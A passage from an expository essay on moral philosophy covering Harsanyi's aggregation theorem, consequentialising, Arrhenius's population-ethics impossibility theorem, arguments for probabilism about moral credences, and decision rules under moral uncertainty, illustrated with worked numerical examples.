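- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
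- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall also meets them.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

So adding up people's utilities, on suitably chosen scales, gives the overall ranking. To see why, suppose Ann and another patient, Ben, need the same painkiller, but there is only one full dose.

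| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose to Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Full dose to Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Half a dose each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that a full dose for Ann is exactly as good overall as a full dose for Ben. A coin toss for the full dose gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, which is better for both than half a dose. By the Pareto principle, the coin toss is better overall than splitting the dose. By independence, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. So giving Ann the full dose is better than splitting it. Adding up their utilities gives the same ranking, with 1 for the full dose and 0.8 for the split, although adding utilities was not one of the premises.

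Someone who wants to split the dose has to reject a premise. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto principle. The coin toss is a better prospect for each patient, but it is certain to leave one with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond doubted in 1967 that the overall ranking should satisfy independence. Tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the dose to Ann, yet independence implies that the two are equally good.

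The theorem also doesn't guarantee that everyone counts equally. In the example, equal weights came from the extra assumption that a full dose is as good for one patient as for the other. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's premises alone support only a weighted sum of welfare. (Hänni and Popper apply the same theorem with moral theories in the place of people.)

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

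Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, while Harsanyi's sum adds up numbers derived from gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these could be different quantities. Suppose half a dose gives each of two patients 60% of the relief of a full one, but both like taking chances and would swap half a dose for any chance of a full one above 40%. Harsanyi took the individual rankings to be people's preferences, so the utility of half a dose is 0.4. His sum is then 0.8 if the dose is split and 1 if one patient gets all of it, but splitting produces 1.2 units of relief and giving it all to one patient produces 1. A utilitarian who adds up relief would split the dose, and Harsanyi's theorem would then count against utilitarianism.

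Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call them welfare, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but thinks he had a good reason to, because it is unclear what the 60% could mean. She compares it to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. Everyone can tell which package is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, people before the 1940s could say which of two lives was better without a settled meaning for "how much better". If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a more exact meaning and then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his premises.

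Greaves considers other ways to fix a scale of welfare. One counts the distinct levels of happiness between two states, and another uses a physical quantity in the brain that underlies happiness. Neither necessarily reflects how much a change matters to the person, whereas a ranking of gambles does to some degree. She calls her conclusion tentative, and it would not hold if "welfare" already had a definite scale.

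Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) added assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem until its conclusion had a utilitarian meaning. Greaves objected that if the word "welfare" has no definite scale, a new symbol for it has none either. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considered John Broome and Mathias Risse's defence of Harsanyi. He agreed that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but did not think their defence settled the normative question.

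If Greaves is right, the dispute is only about what to call the numbers. The three premises still favour the full dose whatever we call them, so the strength of the case for adding up depends on those premises.

### Giving other moral theories a value function

Many moral theories forbid acts that would have the best results, such as killing one person to save five. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Some philosophers try to turn rival theories into versions of consequentialism by counting morally important features of an act as part of its outcome. This is called consequentialising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its usual purpose has been to find a form of consequentialism without utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications. For example, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*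 describes how a total ban on lying can become the rule that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Such a value breaks the continuity condition, because even the smallest chance of having to lie would be too much to accept for an ordinary benefit.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that this strategy has limits. He defined consequentialism as the claim that right acts are those that come out top in one complete ranking of possible worlds. A theory can take this form exactly when it meets three conditions:

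- Agent neutrality: which outcomes are permissible to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

A theory on which nobody may violate a right, even to prevent others from violating more rights, fails agent neutrality. If the choice is between a world where only I violate a right and a world where only you do, then under this theory I should choose the second and you should choose the first, so we can't both be following the same ranking of worlds. A theory with absolute rights that sometimes conflict allows moral dilemmas.

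Brown's main example of a theory that fails dominance is a form of satisficing, the view that an act can be right if it is good enough. On this version, an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best one available. In a choice between worlds with total welfare of 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If a world with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available.

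An obvious response is to give each agent a separate ranking, so that my lies are worse relative to me and yours are worse relative to you. Brown represents this by ranking pairs, each consisting of a world and a person. Nobody ever has to choose between a world relative to me and a world relative to you, so how those two pairs rank against each other makes no difference to what is right. Many rankings therefore fit the same theory, and Brown concludes that no single thing deserves to be called "the good". A defender of consequentialising could fairly ask why that matters, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities aren't unique either, and people ignore the arbitrary part.

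In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that even if the technique works, putting the distinction between killing and letting die into the ranking of outcomes undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. He says that consequentialism is compelling because of a view of action on which only outcomes matter, and that this view leaves no room for the distinction.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by the account of reasons that Vallinder borrowed, rather than by a ranking of outcomes. This account specifies which properties matter in each context and how they weigh against each other. They illustrate the need for it with an example from Sen about cake. A polite guest may take any piece except the biggest. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one. If the large piece is gone,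 the medium one is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. No fixed ranking of the three pieces gives both results, but a theory can do so by treating "being the biggest piece on offer" as a property that matters. One could instead count "the medium piece when it is the biggest" as a separate option, but if every option belongs to only one context, a ranking can fit any set of verdicts.

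The representation also distinguishes theories that permit the same acts for different reasons. One theory might forbid lying because lies violate a duty, and another because lies make the world worse. Brown's definition treats them as the same because it depends only on which acts are right. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Even a complete record of someone's moral verdicts would not reveal the reasons behind them.

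### Adding people

Parfit's puzzle about populations, which Parent and Benzmüller examined with automated provers, requires more of numbers than the theorem about gambles provides. Zero can no longer be arbitrary, because it has to mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Levels of welfare must also be comparable between people. Granting both, take three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
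|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Adding the extra 100 people harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. B has a higher average than A+ and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. If both judgments are right, B is better than A.

The same reasoning applies to B. We can add 200 people at 3.2, then move to a population of 400 people who are all at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 1.07, and after twenty there are about 105 million people at about 0.12. Each population is supposed to be better than the one before, so a vast number of lives barely worth living would be better than 100 excellent ones. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

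*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) examines three theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One of them, critical-level utilitarianism, subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If the critical level is 5, the 100 extra people in A+, each with welfare 4, contribute 100 × (4 − 5) = −100. This makes A+ worse than A, which blocks the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. But adding ten people with welfare −1 contributes 10 × (−1 − 5) = −60, so the theory implies that it is better to create ten people whose lives are bad for them than a hundred whose lives are good. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

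Yew-Kwang Ng's theory multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows more slowly as the population increases. It leads to the same result. In one of Arrhenius's examples, the population starts as one person with welfare 100. Adding two people with welfare 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person with welfare −1 gives about 94, so the theory ranks adding the person with negative welfare as better.

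Theodore Sider's theory avoids that problem by giving full weight to the best-off person and progressively less to each happy person further down the order. If each counts half as much as the one before, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while a pair at 14 and 4 is worth 14 + 2 = 16. The theory therefore ranks the unequal pair higher, even though their total welfare is lower. Sider rejected his own theory because of how it treats inequality.

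### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius then proved that no theory that ranks populations by welfare alone can meet all six of these conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
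- Limited priority: for some number of people, adding that many excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same total number of barely good lives.
- No Repugnant Conclusion: some equal population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of barely good ones.
- No Sadistic Conclusion: it is never better to add bad lives than good ones.
- No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare, where that welfare is positive.

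Rejecting the claim that adding good lives never makes things worse blocks Parfit's argument, but the theorem still applies because the list doesn't include that claim.

The proof compares five populations. It uses four barely positive welfare levels, numbered 1 to 4 from lowest to highest, and a group of excellent lives, called the core, that is large enough to satisfy the fourth condition.

| Population | Members |
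|---|---|
| Flat | everyone at level 2 |
| Crowded | the core, more excellent lives, and a great many people at level 1 |
| Blemished | the core, the same extra excellent lives, and one slightly bad life |
| Small addition | the core and a few people at level 4 |
| Large addition | the core and a great many people at level 3 |

Flat, Crowded and Large addition are the same size. Flat is at least as good as Crowded, because everyone in Flat is equally well off and its average welfare is higher. Crowded is at least as good as Blemished, because otherwise adding a bad life would be better than adding good ones. Limited priority implies that Blemished is at least as good as Small addition.

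The step from Small addition to Large addition is a proof by contradiction. The core alone is at least as good as an equal population at level 4, which is at least as good as Large addition if the group at level 3 is big enough to pull the average below 4. Suppose Large addition were better than Small addition. Then the core alone would also be better than Small addition, so adding the few people at level 4 would be bad. By the addition condition, adding the larger, worse-off group would be at least as bad, so Large addition could not be better than Small addition after all. Small addition is therefore at least as good as Large addition.

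Together, these steps imply that Flat is at least as good as Large addition. But Large addition is better by dominance, because everyone in it is at level 3 or higher and everyone in Flat is at level 2.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, continued this work with weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates the conditions of six of his theorems. Each theorem includes a version of dominance that applies only to comparisons with a perfectly equal population.

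### Which principle to give up

If there are truths of this kind, the theorem shows that at least one of the conditions or background assumptions is false. As with any inconsistent set of beliefs, logic alone cannot settle which to give up.

*Revisiting variable-value population principles* lists R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among the philosophers who suggest that the Repugnant Conclusion may be acceptable. One argument for this view is that nobody can really imagine 105 million lives, so our sense that they matter less than 100 excellent ones may be unreliable. Arrhenius was unconvinced by the arguments he had seen, and his 2011 paper describes a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On a theory that simply adds up welfare, a population of 1,000 people in misery at −10 and 200,000 people at 0.1 is better than A, because its total is 10,000. Difficulty in imagining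 large numbers may explain away some of the reluctance to accept this, but it is not hard to imagine the 1,000 miserable lives.

Another response is to reject transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes can depend on which two are compared. Equality might matter when comparing B with A+, for instance, but not when comparing A+ with A. One could then hold that A+ is no worse than A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. This blocks Parfit's argument and Arrhenius's proof, which uses transitivity several times. It has a serious drawback, because no assignment of numbers can represent a circular ranking. Someone choosing among all three populations would also find no stable best option, since each has an alternative that is better or at least no worse.

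Rejecting completeness is less drastic. If A+ is neither better nor worse than A, nor exactly as good, then A+ is "not worse" than A without being at least as good. So B can be better than A+ without being better than A. Arrhenius agrees that his proof fails without completeness, but he asks why populations should be incomparable if welfare is the only thing that matters and we can compare the welfare of different people. He finds incomparability easier to believe if other values, such as liberty, also count.

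Someone who is unsure which of the six conditions to reject can spread her doubt among them, within limits set by the theorem. Suppose she is certain of transitivity, completeness and the other background assumptions, and her credences follow the rules of probability. Since the six conditions cannot all be true, her credences in them can add up to at most 5. She could be certain of five and reject the sixth, or give each a credence of about 0.83, but she could not give each a credence of 0.9.

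## Whether degrees of moral belief should follow the probability calculus

Someone could have credence 0.9 in each of Arrhenius's six conditions while knowing that at least one of them is false. This breaks the rules of probability, but mathematicians worked out those rules for dice and cards, and moral opinions may not have to obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* uses "probabilism" for the view that credences ought to obey these rules. The three standard arguments for probabilism are based on betting, accuracy and representation theorems. Vallinder addresses readers who already accept probabilism for claims about the weather and asks whether any problems arise when the claims are moral.

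### Betting on a moral claim

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose the diner has credence 0.6 that ordering the meat is wrong and 0.6 that it is not wrong. These credences add up to 1.2, but they should add up to 1. Suppose also that the diner will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true at a price that matches the diner's credence in the claim, which is 60p for a credence of 0.6. A bookmaker sells the diner one ticket on each claim, for £1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the diner loses 20p whether or not ordering the meat is wrong. If the credences had added up to 0.8, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from the diner for 80p and collected £1. No Dutch book of this kind can be made against a diner whose credences follow the rules of probability.

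An obvious objection is that nobody could settle bets on moral claims. Vallinder answers that the same is true of many ordinary bets, such as one on how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out. A critic could reply that we at least know what would settle that bet. Vallinder then imagines that God will announce the moral answer, and adds that the bettor only needs to believe this will happen.

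The argument is more convincing if the bets are only an illustration. The philosopher David Christensen describes "simple agents", who value only money and value each pound as much as the last. A simple agent's credences commit her to regarding certain prices for bets as fair, even if she never bets. If betting at those prices would guarantee a loss, Christensen concludes, the credences themselves are defective.

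His version also avoids a problem specific to morality. A pound might matter more if utilitarianism is true than if an egalitarian theory is, so a ticket's value could depend on which theory must be true for it to pay out. A simple agent, by definition, ignores this difference. But she also ignores her own moral convictions when she bets, and Vallinder admits that anyone who finds that irrational will find the argument weaker.

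One can also doubt that credences determine prices in this way. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has a method for basing decisions on inconsistent credences that avoids all Dutch books, provided the credences meet some conditions weaker than consistency.

The Dutch book argument does not require ground truth, because the diner loses whichever answer is correct. For the same reason, it gives no reason to prefer credences of 0.6 and 0.4 to credences of 0.1 and 0.9.

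### Getting closer to the truth

The accuracy argument uses distance from the truth instead of money. The forecaster's penalty was the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, and we can score the diner in the same way. If ordering the meat is wrong, the perfect credences are 1 that it is wrong and 0 that it is not, so the diner's penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. The penalty is the same if ordering the meat is not wrong. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.50 in both cases, so the diner can get closer to the truth without knowing whether ordering the meat is wrong.

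This result depends on how we measure distance. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, the diner's penalty is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in both cases, and no other pair of credences does better in both. Defenders of the argument must therefore reject this measure. They argue that a rational person should expect her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative, since otherwise she would have grounds to abandon them. With the plain difference, someone with credence 0.7 in rain expects a penalty of 0.42 if she keeps it and only 0.30 if she raises it to 1. With the squared difference, she expects 0.21 if she keeps it and 0.30 if she raises it to 1.

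Measures that meet this requirement are called strictly proper. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that, on any such measure, if a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate in every possible situation. If a set of credences obeys the rules, no other set is more accurate in every possible situation.

A moral belief can be closer to the truth only if moral claims are true or false, but nobody needs to be able to find out which. The argument also assumes that accuracy is the only basic goal of belief, and Vallinder sees no reason to think that moral beliefs have a further goal that ordinary beliefs lack.

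### From judgements to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given and derives utilities, while other representation theorems derive both. They show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, she ranks options as if she had probabilistic credences and maximised expected utility. The argument for probabilism combines this result with the premise that rationality requires preferences to meet those conditions.

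Preferences are a poor guide to moral belief, because someone who spends £20 on dinner instead of giving it to charity may not care much about morality. Stefan Riedener therefore starts from judgements about which options are morally better, given the person's uncertainty about moral value. His theorem represents these judgements as rankings by expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of the values that different moral theories assign to it, each multiplied by the person's credence in that theory.

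This seems to require that every theory's values share a scale. If the diner has credence p in theory A, the expected choiceworthiness of the meat is −90p + 10(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this equals 0, so the two meals are equally good. If we multiplied theory B's numbers by ten, it would still rank the meals the same way, but the meals would be equally good at p ≈ 0.53 instead. A person whose judgements fit the theorem has in effect settled how the units of value in all the theories she takes seriously convert into one another.

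Some moral theories have no units of value to exchange. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger on his view. Other theories hold that pleasure and beauty cannot be compared. It seems wrong to call someone irrational for giving such theories some credence. Vallinder concludes that these theorems cannot justify probabilism for moral claims in general. This is a significant loss, because Christensen thinks this may be the kind of argument committed probabilists take most seriously.

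A different kind of theorem starts from comparisons of confidence, such as "abortion is at least as likely to be wrong as eating meat is". In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proposed four conditions on such judgements. Two are transitivity and completeness, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but for "at least as likely as". The other two are:

- Additivity: if a third claim is incompatible with both of two others, adding "or" and the third claim to each leaves the comparison unchanged.
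- Normality: no claim is more likely than a logical truth or less likely than a contradiction.

De Finetti conjectured that any judgements meeting these conditions could be represented by probabilities. A counterexample published in 1959 refuted the conjecture, but in 1964 Dana Scott found a stronger condition that is sufficient when the number of possibilities is finite. These theorems don't involve how good anything is, so they don't require a way to compare value across moral theories.

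### Imprecise credences

Completeness is the hardest of these conditions to defend. The diner may think factory farming is more likely to be wrong than eating eggs, but have no view about how the likelihood of either compares with that of modesty being a virtue. Having no view does not seem irrational, and may even be the right response to limited evidence. Vallinder points out that physicists know Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures. If welfare and equality both matter, we are unlikely ever to know the exchange rate between them that precisely.

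Such a person can have imprecise credences, which philosophers represent by a set of probability functions instead of one. The diner's credence in theory A might be the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6. The diner counts one claim as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set agrees. Rationality still requires that the diner could fill in the missing comparisons without contradiction, so the existing comparisons must fit together as probabilities would.

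Imprecision can make learning impossible. Suppose the diner has no evidence about theory A, so their set of credences includes every number strictly between 0 and 1. They then get evidence that is four times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule moves 0.1 to about 0.31 and 0.5 to 0.8, but credences that started close to 0 stay close to 0. The updated set still contains every number strictly between 0 and 1, and would do so after any amount of such evidence.

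One solution Vallinder suggests is to permit imprecise credences whose width is not determined by the evidence. The diner could then start with a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and the same evidence would shift it to a range of 0.5 to about 0.86. But the diner would have no evidence for choosing 0.2 and 0.6 over other endpoints. Some philosophers also argue that no reasonable measure of accuracy can favour imprecise credences. If they are right, one could not accept both this approach and the accuracy argument.

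### Changing one's mind about a ranking

Some philosophers deny that moral judgements come in degrees at all. Nissan-Rozen, in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, argues that all-or-nothing judgements make it impossible to reason properly about which acts are better than others. Suppose Clara ranks telling a painful truth above staying silent, and staying silent above telling a kind lie. He proposes three conditions on how she should revise this ranking:

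- If she accepts a comparison that already fits her ranking, the ranking stays the same.
- If she accepts one that conflicts with it, her new ranking includes the new comparison.
- If she accepts two consistent comparisons, their order does not affect where she ends up.

No rule for revising rankings meets all three. Suppose an argument persuades Clara that the lie is better than the truth, and call her new ranking R. Suppose she also hears an argument that the truth is better than silence. If she hears this argument first, it changes nothing because she already agrees, so she still ends up with R. If she hears it second, she must end up ranking the truth above silence. Since the order cannot matter, R must also rank the truth above silence, so R is lie, truth, silence, from best to worst.

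But she might instead have heard an argument that silence is better than the lie, which also fits her original ranking. By the same reasoning, R must rank silence above the lie, so R's order is silence, lie, truth, which contradicts the order derived earlier.

With degrees of belief, an argument for something Clara already thinks likely can make her more confident of it, so hearing that argument first does make a difference. Her final credence can still be the same in either order. Suppose one argument raises her credence in a claim from 0.2 to 0.4 and another then raises it to 0.6. If each argument multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, hearing them in the opposite order raises her credence from 0.2 to 0.36 and then to 0.6.

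Degrees of belief also help explain how someone can coherently lean towards each of several claims that are jointly inconsistent. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but impermissible to push a man in front of it to save the five. Nissan-Rozen accepts both judgements, and after long reflection he also tends to think that there is no morally significant difference between the cases. These three claims cannot all be true. But someone could give credence 1/3 to each of the three possibilities in which exactly one claim is false. She would then have credence 2/3 in each claim and 0 in all three together, which is coherent.

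This is a good argument for degrees of belief, but it doesn't show that the degrees should be probabilities. Nissan-Rozen relies on the general arguments for that. A defender of all-or-nothing judgements can also reply that Clara could remember the arguments as well as her ranking. If she works out the ranking again from all the arguments she has heard, the order in which she heard them need not matter, and a list of arguments is not obviously a degree of belief.

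### If moral truths are necessary

If basic moral truths hold in every possible world, uncertainty about them looks incoherent. Probability theory assigns 1 to anything true in every possibility, so an ideal reasoner would apparently give each such truth credence 1 and each falsehood 0. The arguments for probabilism, which were meant to show that moral credences should be coherent, would then show that they should be correct. If theory A is necessarily true, anyone who bets against it is certain to lose, and in every possible world credence 1 in it is more accurate than any other credence. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, lists assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty.

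Vallinder answers with an account of sure loss from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone in the early nineteenth century who bet that water is not H₂O was certain to lose, but because of ignorance of chemistry rather than incoherence. On Mahtani's account, a loss is sure in the relevant sense only if it would occur whatever the non-logical words in the bets meant. The diner who pays £1.20 for tickets on "wrong" and "not wrong" would lose money whatever "wrong" meant, whereas someone who bets against theory A loses only because of what the theory's words actually mean. The same test works for accuracy.

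Another reply, which Yeo proposes in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, is to treat the probabilities as evidential, or as the degrees of belief that it is rational to have given our uncertainty. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, similarly recommends using epistemic probabilities of moral claims rather than subjective ones. In mathematics, likewise, the trillionth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who has not looked it up can reasonably give each of the ten digits credence 0.1. A reasoner with unlimited powers would know the digit, and perhaps the moral truths too.

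This seems right for limited reasoners like us, but standard probability theory also demands certainty about every logical truth, which no human can achieve. A defender therefore has to explain why our limits excuse doubt about morality but not about logic. Mahtani's test gives a principled answer, although it doesn't separate truths by how hard they are to see, since a long theorem of pure logic can be much harder to see than the wrongness of cruelty. Limited reasoners also haven't thought of every moral theory, so they can't spread their credence over a complete list. And there is no accepted procedure for choosing between theories A and B, as there is for calculating a digit of π by computer.

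### Certainty without belief

Michael Smith challenged non-cognitivists by arguing that strength of disapproval cannot represent both how sure a person is and how important they take the matter to be. Mild disapproval of eating meat, for example, could mean being sure that it is slightly wrong or suspecting that it is gravely wrong. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) reports that Smith calls these two dimensions certitude and importance, and that he adds a third, robustness, which is how stable the certitude is when new information arrives.

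Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some versions of non-cognitivism can represent both certitude and importance. He uses Mark Schroeder's view that to think stealing is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for it. How strongly someone is for blaming can represent certitude, and how severe the blame is can represent importance. Someone who is sure that eating meat is slightly wrong is strongly for mild blame, while someone who suspects that it is gravely wrong is weakly for severe blame.

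Schroeder developed this structure to deal with the word "not". Disapproval of stealing can represent the thought that stealing is wrong, but simple non-cognitivism has nothing to represent the thought that stealing is *not* wrong. Failing to disapprove is not enough, because someone who has never considered stealing also fails to disapprove of it. For Schroeder, to think that stealing is not wrong is to be for *not* blaming people for stealing. The difficulty with "not" is part of the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain how moral sentences can combine with and contradict each other if they express attitudes. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving that problem can also answer Smith.

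A second scale does not automatically obey the rules of probability. It is unclear what being for blame to degree 0.5 would mean, or why the degrees of being for blame and being for not blaming should add up to 1. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* reports that critics have found several non-cognitivist answers inadequate, including Sepielli's. Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, proposes that moral doubt is the degree to which someone has conflicting attitudes to the same thing. But a person can feel strongly both ways or hardly care at all, so the strengths of these attitudes do not obviously add up to a fixed total. The accuracy argument is especially hard for non-cognitivists to adopt, because they would first have to explain what it means for an attitude to be close to the truth.

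### Lewis on desire and belief about the good

In papers published in 1988 and 1996, David Lewis argued that the "desire-as-belief" thesis conflicts with decision theory. The thesis connects moral belief to motivation by saying that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good.

Let A be the claim that Clara gives to charity and G the claim that her giving would be good. Write V(A) for how much she desires A and C for her credences. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

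1. V(A) = C(G). This is the thesis.
2. After she learns A, her desire for A equals C(G | A). This applies the thesis to her new credences.
3. Learning A does not change how much she desires A. Lewis's critics call this assumption Invariance.
4. So C(G) = C(G | A). Her credence that giving is good must be independent of whether she gives.

The two claims must stay independent whatever she learns, but some evidence makes them dependent. Suppose she starts with credence 0.5 in each claim and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has probability 0.25. She then learns that at least one of the claims is true. Three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3. Her credence in G is now 2/3, but her credence in G given A is 1/2. Line 4 is therefore false, so if Invariance holds, the thesis is false.

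Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reject Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis himself used. That theory measures desire for something by how welcome the news of it would be. Once Clara learns it, it is no longer news, so her desire for it can change, which blocks line 3.

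Without assuming Invariance, Stefánsson and Bradley also refute every version of the thesis that implies only two levels of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that desire should match expected goodness instead, which allows for many levels. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, showed that Broome's proposal and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

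Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point to another gap in Lewis's argument. The calculation assumed that G stayed the same when Clara learned something, but if what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, "giving is good" may express a different claim afterwards. These results don't prevent Clara from having a credence of 2/3 that giving is good, but they make it risky to infer that credence from how much she wants to give.

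## Choosing an act when several moral theories might be true

Suppose the diner has credence 0.2 in theory A, which gives the animal's welfare full weight, and 0.8 in theory B, which gives it none. The diner still has to choose a meal. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call an option appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer no other. Philosophers disagree about which rule identifies the appropriate option.

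### Following the likeliest theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of acting on whichever theory one finds most probable. The diner gives B the higher credence and so orders the meat, without having to compare the −90 under A with the +10 under B. But the diner would order the meat even if A's figure were −90 million and the credence in A were 0.49, which is hard to accept.

The rule's result also depends on how we count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives the other 10% to egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests. If she divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Egoism is then her favourite theory, so the rule requires her to act on it even when she is 90% sure that doing so is wrong.

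My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the act most likely to be permissible, avoids this problem. Newberry and Ord illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Her first three theories are forms of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts, and the fourth is a rule against eating pork.

| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
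| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

Kira's favourite theory permits only the pork pie, but the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, with a 50% chance. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible also ignores stakes. Under Human Welfare, the curry is wrong only because Kira would enjoy it a little less than the pie, yet this rule gives that small loss the same importance as the slaughter of a pig.

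### Weighing the stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes account of both probability and stakes. Ordering the meat has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, and the vegetarian meal has 0. The diner should therefore abstain, despite being 80% sure that the animal's welfare doesn't matter. The two meals are tied at a credence of 0.1 in A, and below that the diner should order the meat. At 0.05, for example, the meat has an expected choiceworthiness of +5.

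MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule wherever the calculation is possible. It treats moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. For example, someone who thinks a mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous usually doesn't eat it, even though it is probably safe.

The diner's verdict again depends on the scale. If we multiply B's numbers by ten, the meat scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−90) = 62, and the diner should order it. A shared scale seems natural in this example, because both theories count units of welfare and differ only about whose welfare counts. It is much less clear how many units of Kira's enjoyment would equal one violation of a rule against pork.

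One response is to rescale the theories so that the values they give the options are equally spread out. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compared ways of doing this and found normalising by variance the most promising. To normalise this way, we take the value a theory gives each option, subtract the theory's average value across the options, and divide by the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from that average).

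With only two meals, A's values become −1 for the meat and +1 for the vegetarian meal, and B's become +1 and −1. The meat then scores 0.6 and the vegetarian meal −0.6. The diner orders the meat, and would do so however much the animal suffered. With two theories and two options, normalising gives the same verdict as My Favourite Theory.

Adding a third option can make the stakes matter again. Suppose the restaurant also serves an egg dish that raises the diner's welfare by 8 units and lowers a hen's by 10.

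| | Theory A | Theory B | A rescaled | B rescaled | Expected value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | −90 | 10 | −1.41 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Egg dish | −2 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Vegetarian meal | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | −1.39 | −0.96 |

The egg dish wins because it is nearly the best option under A and not much worse than the meat under B.

Now suppose the restaurant adds a foie gras that the diner wouldn't enjoy, worth −500 under A and 0 under B. It is worse than the meat under both theories, but it stretches A's scale so much that the gap between the meat and the eggs under A shrinks from 2.10 to 0.43. The meat now scores 1.02 and the eggs 0.76, so adding a dish the diner would never order changes the choice from eggs to meat.

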